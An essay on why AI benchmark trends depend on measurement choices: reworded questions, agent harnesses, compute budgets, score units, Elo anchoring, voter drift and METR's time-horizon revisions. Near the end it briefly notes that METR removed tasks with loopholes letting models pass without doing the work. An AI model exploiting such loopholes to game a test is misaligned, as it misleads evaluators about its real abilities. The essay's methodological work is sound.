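Maintainers sometimes reword questions to make memorised answers less useful. The new wording can change scores even for models that have memorised nothing. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, about 20 times per problem. A second model rejected rewordings that changed the answer. Eight open models of 7 to 34 billion parameters then answered every version.

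On average, models got 45.9% of the problems right in the original wording but wrong in at least one rewording. For another 28.8%, they got the original wrong but at least one rewording right. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K problems. It would have scored 38.2% if it had to get every version of a problem right, and 99.2% if one right version was enough.

These are extremes over many attempts, so they do not predict what would happen if maintainers reworded a test once. Thakur and colleagues also found that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain. This is partly because a model that starts at 93.4% can gain at most 6.6 points but can lose far more.

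The effect of a single rewording depended on its type. Adding blank space turned 11.7% of correct answers into wrong ones, which gives some idea of how often answers change when almost nothing else does. Breaking a problem into a series of smaller questions did so for 48.9%. Some of those failures may be due to faulty rewordings. In one example, Phi-4 correctly added up the thickness of four books, but after this type of rewording it replied that it didn't have enough information. The part of the new version that Thakur and colleagues print contains none of the measurements, so Phi-4 may have been right. No human checked the rewordings. When other language models wrote, checked and marked them, the share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 45.9% to between 34% and 36%.

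For a trend, the net change in score matters more than the number of answers that flip. If a new wording makes ten correct answers wrong and ten wrong answers correct, the score stays the same. A drop in the average could mean that the old wording was familiar to the models or that the new one is harder. Xiao and Cheng found that paraphrasing HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, lowered the scores of clean models, which had not been trained on the test questions, by about 21 points. They subtracted a clean model's drop from every other model's. After this correction, models deliberately trained on the test questions still lost 19 points on average across four benchmarks, while models trained only on legitimate practice questions lost nothing. The check failed for models trained on the paraphrases, which Xiao and Cheng could detect only with newly generated questions.

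Replacing questions regularly gives developers less time to train on them. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend benchmarks with new questions every month, along with private test sets. But difficulty may then change every month too. Rerunning a few frozen models on each new set would measure that change, and a model whose training ended before anyone wrote the questions cannot have memorised them.

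## Changes in the setup around the model

Scores can rise even when the questions and answer key stay the same, because testers may give a model better software, more time or a larger budget. When Epoch AI upgraded its SWE-bench Verified harness in February 2026, it re-ran key models with unchanged weights and reported that their scores improved significantly.

The harness matters most for *agents*, models that work through a task in many steps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points out that the harness supplies the prompt and tools, handles errors, condenses the record of earlier steps when it gets too long, and ends the run after a set number of steps. A poor choice in any of these can make a model fail a task it could otherwise solve.

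### How much the harness matters

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching harnesses changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The interface that carries requests to the model can also affect scores. On tau-bench, a test of simulated customer service, the developer MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one.

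*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared harnesses built for a single benchmark with a general-purpose harness. The specialised harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Meng and colleagues cite this work to support the claim that the harness can affect scores as much as the model does, and Epoch AI takes the same view of SWE-bench Verified.

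The public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard allows a rough check of that claim. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) identified the model and harness behind each entry where the records allowed. For models that appeared in at least two harnesses, the median gap between the best and worst harness was 15.6 points. For harnesses that appeared with at least two models, the median gap between models was 12.0 points. The top thirty entries span only 8.8 points, so a change of harness could easily reorder them.

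These gaps come from uncontrolled comparisons, so some may have other causes. A skilled team may choose a better harness and also tune it more carefully. Three entries submitted on different dates with the same model and the same named harness scored 39.6%, 55.4% and 62.8%. Model names are also unreliable. Liu and colleagues had to standardise inconsistent names by hand, and Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, so part of that model's range of 33.6% to 63.4% may reflect a change of model.

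*FromPitch2Board* (2026) describes a cleaner test in which two models played a football management game in each of four harnesses. Scores in three of the harnesses were 0.18 to 0.48 standardised units higher than in the simplest one, while the two models never differed by more than 0.09. But the models were closely matched, and replacing one with a weaker model would have made the choice of model look more important. Small tests can also exaggerate harness effects. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o solved 10 of 15 tasks in one harness and 6 in another, but a different model's score rose from 11 to 13 in an exact rerun.

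More elaborate harnesses do not always help. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well in a simple loop of actions and results as in Claude Code, which did better in 50.7% of random resamplings of the data. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex harness beat METR's own in only 14.5% of resamplings. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the test could have missed a modest one. METR also notes that people usually check in on Claude Code and Codex as they work, whereas its tasks run without human input.

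Stronger models may depend less on the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists SWE-bench Verified scores ranging from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet across six harnesses, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 across three harnesses. A range across three harnesses will usually be narrower than one across six, but probably not by this much. If the pattern holds, moving every model to a better harness will shrink the measured lead of new models over old ones.

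### Thinking time, attempts and money

Giving a model more compute for each task does not reliably raise its score. Kapoor and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and the higher setting gave an equal or lower score in 21 of them. When METR raised the token limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

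Extra attempts help less when a model keeps failing in the same way. On hard competitive programming problems, Meng and colleagues found that models released before September 2024 succeeded on 3.8% of single attempts and solved 7.0% of the problems at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts had been independent, they would have solved 19.6% at least once. Newer models solved 27.6% in one attempt. GPT-5 gained much more from repeated attempts on FrontierMath.

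Benchmarks may still understate what a model can do with a large budget. In their paper on open-world evaluations, Kapoor and colleagues point out that Anthropic spent about $20,000 to have Claude agents write a C compiler, and that nobody can afford to repeat such a test hundreds of times. They recommend reporting success rates per dollar where possible.

Dollars are a poor measure of effort, however. The same researchers spent about $1,000 on having an agent build and publish an iPhone app, but only $25 of that went to developing the app. The rest paid for repeated checks on whether Apple had finished its review. A fixed dollar limit also allows more tokens whenever prices fall. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release, so the same budget later bought five times as many tokens.

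### Why leaderboards cannot separate the model from the harness

Companies and testers nearly always run new models in new harnesses. A typical leaderboard therefore fills only two of the four cells in a table like this invented one:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | not tested |
| New model | not tested | 70% |

If the old model would score 65% in the new harness, the new model is only 5 points better there. If the old model would score 42%, the new one is 28 points better. The published scores fit both cases. The same problem appears when the item response model has a separate term for the harness:

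logit p = model ability + harness ability − difficulty

Separating a model's ability from the effect of its harness requires testing some models in both old and new harnesses. If new models appear only in new harnesses and old models only in old ones, adding 1 to the ability of every new model and subtracting 1 from the effect of every new harness leaves all the predictions unchanged.

Real leaderboards contain a few such links. Liu and colleagues identified 30 models and 34 harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, but only 55 of the 1,020 possible pairs had been tested. The links are especially scarce on the longest tasks, where they matter most. On those tasks in METR's data, Meng and colleagues found only one newer model in a harness that had also run older ones, and that model had no special training for reasoning.

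*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) used the available links to fit the formula above to four coding benchmarks. Model abilities ranged from −5.0 for GPT-3.5 to 3.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while harness abilities ranged from −1.1 to 1.5, excluding one very low outlier. Models therefore differed far more than harnesses over several years of progress. But the 15 strongest models spanned a range of only 2.0, compared with 2.6 for the harnesses. The claim that the harness matters as much as the model is more plausible for today's strongest models than for the whole history.

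The individual harness estimates are weak, because 46 of the 72 harnesses appeared only once. A harness that appeared once with a strong model tended to get a high rating, which suggests that the calculation attributed some of the model's performance to the harness. The formula also assumes that a harness adds the same number of logits to every model on every benchmark. Claude Code got a low rating because Opus 4.5 did better in several other harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but the same model gained almost 10 points from Claude Code on SWE-bench Pro.

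Liu and colleagues found more direct evidence against that assumption. One of the harnesses they compared scored higher than another with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but lower with GPT-4o. The percentage scale cannot explain this reversal, because it only changes the size of a gap. Kapoor and colleagues saw a similar pattern in web browsing, where Claude models did better in one harness and OpenAI models in another. Ge and colleagues warn that their assumption may fail more often as companies train models together with specialised harnesses.

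Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, calculated how far such mismatches limit what a leaderboard can show about models. In simplified notation, their measure of how reliably a benchmark ranks models is

reliability = M / (M + T/n + H/k + E/(nk))

Here M is the variance due to lasting differences between models, T is the variance from models suiting some tasks better than others, and H is the variance from models suiting some harnesses better than others. E is the remaining noise, n is the number of tasks and k is the number of harnesses. As the number of tasks grows, T/n and E/(nk) shrink toward zero, but H/k stays the same.

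Across nine benchmarks, reliability for ranking models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, where 1 is perfect. Adding unlimited tasks would have raised it by at most about 0.10. Reliability for ranking complete systems, each a particular model in a particular harness, ranged from 0.935 to 0.994. Each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, so the figures for models are uncertain, but they suggest that a tester who wants to compare models should often add another harness before writing more tasks.

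### Have new models improved more on hard tasks?

In METR's data, progress seems to have moved towards harder tasks since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. On tasks that take people 15 minutes to an hour, success rates rose by 6 points a year before then and by 37 points a year afterwards. Newer models might be especially good at hard tasks, or newer harnesses might help most on those tasks.

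Meng and colleagues first checked a simpler explanation. As ability rises steadily, scores on easy tasks level off near 100%, while scores on harder tasks begin to rise quickly. To see how much of the shift this would produce, they fitted an item response model with one rising ability and fixed task difficulties. The table gives the yearly gains in percentage points.

| Human time for the task | Before September 2024 | After | After, predicted from one rising ability |
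|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 to 4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31.3 |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 28.7 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 38.8 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 25.6 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 12.9 |

Assuming that a single ability rose over time correctly predicts which tasks improved fastest and accounts for most of the shift. But it fits some rows badly, and tasks longer than four hours improved by 8 points a year more than predicted. We cannot tell from METR's data whether the models or the harnesses caused that excess.

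LiveCodeBench avoids the harness problem because models answer its programming problems directly, and its difficulty labels come from human contests. Meng and colleagues used results for 66 models on 322 easy, 383 medium and 350 hard problems. They froze each model's ability at the value estimated from the easy and medium problems, so that good results on hard problems could not raise it. Next they fitted the results on hard problems with this formula:

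logit p = α × ability + problem effect + δ × new

The problem effect accounts for each problem's difficulty. The variable "new" is 1 for models released since September 2024 and 0 for older ones. The number δ is the extra gain on hard problems that ability does not explain, and α describes how sharply hard problems separate strong models from weak ones.

The researchers could not reliably estimate α and δ together, because newer models also tend to be more able, so a larger α favours them in much the same way as a larger δ. When they tried, even the sign of δ depended on where the calculation started, so they fixed α at several values instead. Setting α to 1, which treats hard problems like the others, gave a δ of 0.45, or 0.40 after they corrected a small bias found in simulations. A gain of 0.40 logits multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5, which is the rise from about 18% to 25%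 mentioned earlier. Their own estimate of α was 0.83, which raises δ to 0.74. The extra gain would disappear only if α were about 1.22.

The result depends heavily on OpenAI's models. Leaving them out cut the uncorrected δ from 0.45 to 0.15. The 95% interval for δ was 0.09 to 0.60 when the researchers allowed for the choice of individual models, but it included zero when they allowed for the choice of model families. The extra gain is therefore fairly well supported for the models in the data, but it may not appear in another company's models.

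Most older models had ten attempts and most newer models had one, which could also have distorted the result. A simpler calculation that weighted every result equally found no extra gain (δ = −0.05). But the same calculation returned −0.09 in simulations where the true δ was 0.45, so its result is not good evidence against the effect. When Meng and colleagues analysed newer models separately by number of attempts, δ was 0.43 for those with ten attempts and 0.50, after correction, for those with one. The difference in attempts is therefore unlikely to have created the effect.

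Thinking time is harder to rule out because many of the newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the data do not record how many tokens they used. Older models still trailed when they got credit for any success in ten attempts, but ten short attempts are not equivalent to one long one. LiveCodeBench therefore removes the harness but does not equalise token use. It also covers only competitive programming. Repeating the study on a new benchmark would be difficult because companies have withdrawn many of the leading older models.

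### Is a better harness a real gain?

People disagree about whether a score that rises because of a better harness shows real progress. The higher score does show progress in what deployed systems can do, because a company that buys a coding agent gets the model and the harness together and benefits from an improvement in either. But it doesn't show that the model's weights are more capable, since an older model might have gained just as much from the new harness.

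The harness is part of the reference standard for the second question, so it has to stay fixed. For the first question, the harness is part of what is being measured, and the reference standard consists of the tasks, the scoring and the spending limit.

The SWE-bench Verified scores in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* show how much the choice of comparison matters:

| Model | Harness | Score |
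|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-agent | 33.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-agent with added tools | 49.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | PatchPilot | 53.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | SWE-agent with added tools | 73.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 or 4.5 | OpenHands | 77.6% |

A curve from the table's first row to its last rises by 44 points. SWE-agent with added tools is the only harness for which the table gives scores for both an older and a newer model. The gain there is 24.2 points, which is the better measure of improvement in the weights. The best newer system beats the best older one by 24.0 points, which is the better measure of improvement in deployed systems. The two gains happen to agree here, but both are far below 44 because the curve starts with a weak harness and ends with a strong one.

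A model cannot edit a file or run a program without a harness, so its ability as an agent always depends on one. A standard harness keeps the conditions equal but may suit some models better than others, which is a good reason to use several. Adapting the harness to each model avoids that problem but, as Epoch AI warns, may tune the whole system to the benchmark. Epoch AI therefore suggests using a standard harness to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to assess the frontier. Comparisons of complete systems also need a spending limit, or a company could appear to make progress by paying for more attempts.

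| Question | What to compare | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| How much better are the new weights? | Old and new models in the same harnesses, preferably several | Tasks, scoring, harnesses and token limits |
| How much better are the systems people can use? | The best older system and the best newer one | Tasks, scoring and spending per task |
| How much did a new harness add? | One frozen model in the old and new harnesses | Tasks, scoring, model and token limits |

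## Changes in the unit and shape of the scale

The unit of the score can change how a trend looks, even if the tasks, marking and harness stay the same. The table shows results for four invented models, released a year apart, on tasks that each take a skilled person 15 minutes.

| Model | Percent correct | Logits | Time horizon in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 0 | 15 |
| Q | 73% | 1 | 60 |
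| R | 88% | 2 | 240 |
| S | 95% | 3 | 960 |

The last column is based on the assumption that a model's log-odds of success fall by 1 whenever a task takes people four times as long. Model Q has log-odds of 1 on the 15-minute tasks, so it would have a 50% chance of success on one-hour tasks, which makes its time horizon 60 minutes.

In percentage points, the yearly gains are 23, 15 and 7, so progress seems to be slowing. In logits, the gain is 1 every year. In minutes, the gains are 45, 180 and 720, and the last model looks like a large jump. Yet all three columns come from the same answers and rank the models in the same order. Converting percentages to minutes stretches the top of the scale much more than the bottom, whereas an offset or a constant factor would treat the whole scale alike. The conversion can therefore bend a straight line even if the unit never changes partway through the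 series.

### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing marking

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models. The typical chart showed scores near zero for successive model sizes, then a steep rise.

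Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps came from the marking. In their simplified account, a model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) gets each token of an answer right with probability

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

Here c is a positive constant and α is negative, so p rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. If an answer has L tokens, the marking requires all of them to be right, and errors are independent, then

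accuracy ≈ p^L

The average number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. For a five-digit answer with one token per digit, four invented models would score as follows.

| Accuracy per digit | All five digits right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

Each model gets one more digit right than the one before, but the share of answers with every digit right stays low and then rises sharply. On a test of 100 questions, the weakest model would most likely score zero and seem to lack the ability. A much longer test would show that it sometimes succeeds.

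Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they scored the same outputs by the approximate number of wrong tokens, the jumps became smooth slopes. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance under the strict rule. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match with the key and one that gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first. That share would be weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks used those rules. A test on Google's LaMDA models is more convincing, because the tasks and models stayed the same. The jumps disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures how far a model's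 stated probabilities are from the correct answer.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues call an approximation. If errors tend to occur together, the formula exaggerates the effect. A model with 70% accuracy per digit gets 17% of five-digit answers right if its errors are independent, but 70% if it always gets either every digit right or every digit wrong.

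Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that better metrics could make performance more predictable but questions how much this helps. People often care about the all-or-nothing result. Someone who needs a correct sum gains little from four correct digits out of five, and a program that fails its tests may be useless. Researchers may also find the smooth metric only after they have seen the jump, when it is too late to predict it.

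Other researchers have found sharp changes that smoother scoring does not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' scores on two collections of exam questions during training. Scores began to improve only after the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain level. The same turning point appeared in accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Even under a continuous measure of error on addition problems, the runs fell into separate clusters instead of spreading evenly around an average.

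*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. This seems right, partly because the two sides often studied different things. Schaeffer and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes, while much of the later evidence comes from changes within a training run or differences between runs. A jump on a benchmark curve could come from the metric or from a real change in the model. Testers can check by rescoring the same stored answers with partial credit and seeing whether the jump remains.

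The same arithmetic applies to agents that work through long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot repair its mistakes, it has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.5%, it has an even chance of finishing a 138-step task. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task the agent can manage. Real agents notice and fix some mistakes, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how a change of half a percentage point in per-step accuracy can look like a doubling of ability.

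### Human time and difficulty for AI

METR's standard calculation of the time horizon assumes that every doubling of the human time makes a task harder for a given AI model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's public data, which cover 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They fitted success rates with

logit p = ability − β × f(log₂ t)

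where t is the human time and β is a slope shared by all the models. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's assumption makes f a straight line, whereas Nguyen and Fithian let it bend, as long as longer tasks never become easier. A fuller version of their method also gives each task its own difficulty, because two tasks that take people equally long may not be equally hard for an AI model.

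The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so for AI models the average 30-minute task is only slightly harder than the average 2-minute task. Moving from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

To check whether the bend was just a quirk of the sample, Nguyen and Fithian fitted their curves to some families of tasks and predicted results on the others. Their estimates beat the straight-line version on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, where the flat part matters most. For most individual models, the data were too noisy to confirm an improvement.

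Errors in the human times may contribute to the bend. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of the true value, and some tasks have only an expert's estimate. But such errors would tend to flatten the whole curve, so they do not easily explain one flat stretch.

Because f bends, a constant doubling time does not mean that ability grows at a constant rate, as it would if f were straight. As an invented example, suppose the step from 3 to 30 minutes adds 1 unit of difficulty and the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours adds 4. Models that gain 2 units of ability a year take six months to complete the first step and two years to complete the second. Each step contains about 3.3 doublings, so the doubling time rises from less than two months to about seven, although ability grows at a constant rate. If the time horizon instead doubles every six months throughout,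 each step takes about 20 months, and ability must grow four times as fast during the second step as during the first.

Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's published figures track ability better than they track human time. After rescaling, their ability estimates matched the logarithms of METR's time horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit). METR's method draws a straight line through the flat region, which cancels most of the distortion that a more accurate conversion into minutes would introduce. The steady doubling of METR's time horizons can therefore be read as a roughly steady yearly gain in ability, measured in logits. The minutes are less reliable, especially for models with time horizons between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, which they describe as entirely empirical.

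Both estimates summarise the same successes and failures, which partly explains why they match so closely. An online post, *How to game the METR plot*, reports that plain accuracy on HCAST, the largest part of METR's task suite, predicts the same trend. The estimates may stop agreeing on tasks longer than the current ones, because Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve is not guaranteed to be straight there and could become flat or steep again.

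Even an accurate time horizon has limited meaning. METR (2026) found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. If this ratio stayed constant, both doubling times would be the same. METR also cautions that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. An AI model that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure may take more work to fix.

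### Ratings that depend on the other models

Some evaluations have no answer key and simply ask which of two models did better. The *Elo* system, originally developed for chess, turns such results into ratings. As *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) sets out, the expected score of model A against model B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points to odds of ten to one. After each comparison, the rating moves by K × (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the adjustment. Many leaderboards instead fit all the results at once with the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same relation between winning chances and differences in strength.

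*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) notes that only differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 100 points to every model's rating changes no prediction, so the maintainers must choose a convention for setting the overall level, and that choice can create or hide a trend.

If a leaderboard keeps its average rating fixed, a model's rating can fall even though the model hasn't changed. In an invented example, the average is held at 1,500, and in January there are two models, A with 1,550 points and B with 1,450. In June, model C joins and beats A as convincingly as A beats B. The ratings become 1,600 for C, 1,500 for A and 1,400 for B. A has lost 50 points without changing, and the top rating has risen by only 50 points, although C is 100 points better than A. If the leaderboard had held B at 1,450 instead, A would have stayed at 1,550 and C would have entered at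 1,650.

Real ratings do move this way. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), adding one new model to a contest raised DeepSeek V3's score from 1963 to 1981. *CHARM* (2025) compared two snapshots of the leaderboard of Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote on answers from two anonymous models. Between the snapshots, one model gained 43 points and another gained 62. The shared 43 points may be only an offset, but the other 19 changed the gap between the two models. For two evenly matched models, a 19-point change would move the expected score from 50% to about 53%.

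LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes a scale anchored to Mixtral-8x7B, whose score is fixed at 1,114, with every other score set relative to it. This removes the offset caused by new models but makes the scale depend on voters' opinion of one model. If voters come to like Mixtral's answers less, every other model seems to improve.

A larger set of anchors reduces that risk. *JP-TL-Bench* (Lin and Lensenmayer, 2026) tests translation between Japanese and English by comparing each new model with 20 frozen ones on 70 passages. A language model picks the better translation in each of the 1,400 pairs. Each calculation includes only one new model, so later models cannot change an earlier model's score. If the maintainers replace the anchors, they give the set a new major version number and warn that scores are no longer directly comparable.

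Frozen anchors keep the scale from drifting, but a one-point gap does not represent the same difference in strength everywhere on it. JP-TL-Bench converts strengths in logits to a score from 0 to 10 with an S-shaped curve. The two best anchors score 9.94 and 9.89, a gap of 0.05 points that corresponds to about 0.6 logits. Two anchors near the middle score 5.12 and 4.67, a gap of 0.45 points that corresponds to less than 0.2 logits. A series of steadily improving translation models would therefore seem to stall just below 10. The scores also depend on the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is also the second-best anchor. If its judgments favor translations like its own, that bias is part of the scale.

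### When voters and their questions change

Anchors cannot fully keep a rating stable if people start asking different questions. A Bradley–Terry rating gives each model a single strength, but models differ in what they are good at. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated four models on two kinds of task while the mix of tasks gradually changed. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on one kind and 20% on the other. Retiring D halfway through changed the ranking of the four, because D's record came almost entirely from the tasks on which it was weak.

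Because the simulation used strong contrasts, it shows that such distortion is possible but not how large it is on Arena. Arena does have the conditions that can produce it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 models without announcing it, in addition to the 47 it publicly listed as retired. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed several of the study's claims and pointed out that two scores the study cited, 1069 and 1054, had overlapping margins of error.

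The voters can change too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models with fixed versions. Voters could choose either answer, call a tie or say that both answers were bad. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Among the 14 pairs with many votes both early and late in the period, the share rose in every pair and went from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

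Most of the rise probably reflects stricter voters rather than harder questions. The share rose by 1.30 points a month even on easy English prompts, and by 1.90 points a month when Chen and colleagues compared each voter only with their own earlier votes. But the data did not include the text of the prompts, so a change in the questions may still explain part of the rise.

Stricter voting on Arena hid a large real improvement in the models. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model on Arena in August 2024 would score about 78% against an average model from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site went from 19.4% at the start of the period to 20.6% at the end. Someone who tracked only that share would have concluded that the models had not improved.

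The stronger model's share of decisive votes, those that chose one answer over the other, was steadier. It fell in the first months after May 2023, when there were few votes, but showed no trend in 2024. Ratings could still be affected, because some leaderboards might count "both are bad" as a tie, and ties pull ratings together. If the stronger model always wins two-thirds of the decisive votes, but decisive votes fall from 70% to 56% of the total, its rating lead shrinks from about 83 points to 66. The scale has then shrunk by a fifth, which is a stretch with a factor below 1, and later progress would seem slower for that reason alone. The drop in decisive votes in this example is close to what Chen and colleagues found within pairs during 2024.

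Frozen models can correct most of the drift. For each model, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change in strictness from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted this change from the model's results. This reduced the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19.

### When "twice as fast" has a meaning

A claim that AI progressed twice as fast in one year as in another compares two distances on a scale, usually in different parts of it. The claim is meaningful only if steps of the same size on the scale are equal in some stated sense. For the invented models P to S, the final year's gain was about a third of the first year's in percentage points, equal to it in logits, and 16 times as large in minutes.

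Equal steps in percentage points represent equal numbers of questions, but they may not represent equal progress. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives the example of a 20-point jump on a set of 300 mathematics problems. The 60 extra solutions might come from a broad improvement or from gaining one skill that many of the problems required. The essay argues that slopes and jumps mean little unless the score has a natural unit, as it says METR's time horizon does. But Nguyen and Fithian's curve shows that equal steps in a natural unit can still differ in difficulty for AI. Doubling the human time always means twice as much human work, but it adds much less difficulty for AI at 5 minutes than at 2 hours.

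A gain of 1 logit should multiply a model's odds of success by about 2.7 on easy and hard questions alike, which testers can check. If the odds rise much more on hard questions, one number cannot describe the gain. Even if the odds rise by the same factor, equal steps in logits are equal only in their effect on the odds of answering that kind of question correctly, and they may differ considerably in economic value.

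AI testers often cannot be sure that a step near the top of their scale equals one near the bottom, though their dates are reliable. Astronomers tracking the Moon had trouble with their clock, but their scale was uniform because an arcsecond is the same angle everywhere on the circle.

Two companies' rates of progress can be compared over the same range of scores without deciding which intervals on the scale are equal. If one company's models take two years to go from 40% to 60% on a test, and another's take one year under the same conventions, the second company is twice as fast over that range, whether the scale is in percentages, logits or minutes. The best score in the whole field passes through each range only once, so any claim that the field has sped up compares different ranges and depends on which intervals count as equal.

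## METR's time horizon before and after its revisions

METR's time horizon is the best-documented case of one AI trend measured under two reference standards. In January 2026, METR changed both its tasks and its harness, then published old and new values for some models. It also ran a few models with only one of these changes, so we can estimate how much each contributed to the difference.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

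Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon to express what AI models can do in terms of human work. For each model, METR fits this formula to the model's successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a person and p is the model's chance of completing it. The values of h and β are the ones that best fit the results. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

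A model's odds of success on a task are (h/t)^β, where h is the model's time horizon, t is the task's length and β is the slope. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the odds are 4 to 1 (an 80% chance) on a 15-minute task and 1 to 4 (20%) on a four-hour task.

The same curve gives the horizon at other success rates. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is 15 minutes for this model. With a slope of 0.5, it would be less than 4 minutes, although the 50% horizon would still be an hour. The values of h and β determine the whole curve, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. METR warns that doing better on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because it flattens the curve.

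METR fits each model separately. It divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family of similar tasks, so nine similar tasks count as much as three unrelated ones. To find the doubling time, it fits a straight line to the logarithms of the models' horizons against their release dates.

### What changed in January 2026

Version 1.0 had 170 tasks, which models attempted in Vivaria, a harness METR built in 2023. For version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, for a total of 228. Among the updated tasks, it changed the definition of 27, the human time of 13, and both for the other 13. Most of the tasks it removed or rewrote had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. The 102 tasks that stayed the same make up less than half of the new suite.

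The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. This made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon under version 1.0 to 2.3 times under version 1.1. METR also replaced Vivaria with Inspect, an open-source harness from the UK AI Security Institute.

METR re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models. Companies had withdrawn some of the others, some needed major changes to work in the new harness, and some had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, but the growth rate changed.

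| Period | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days, with old values for the oldest models |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

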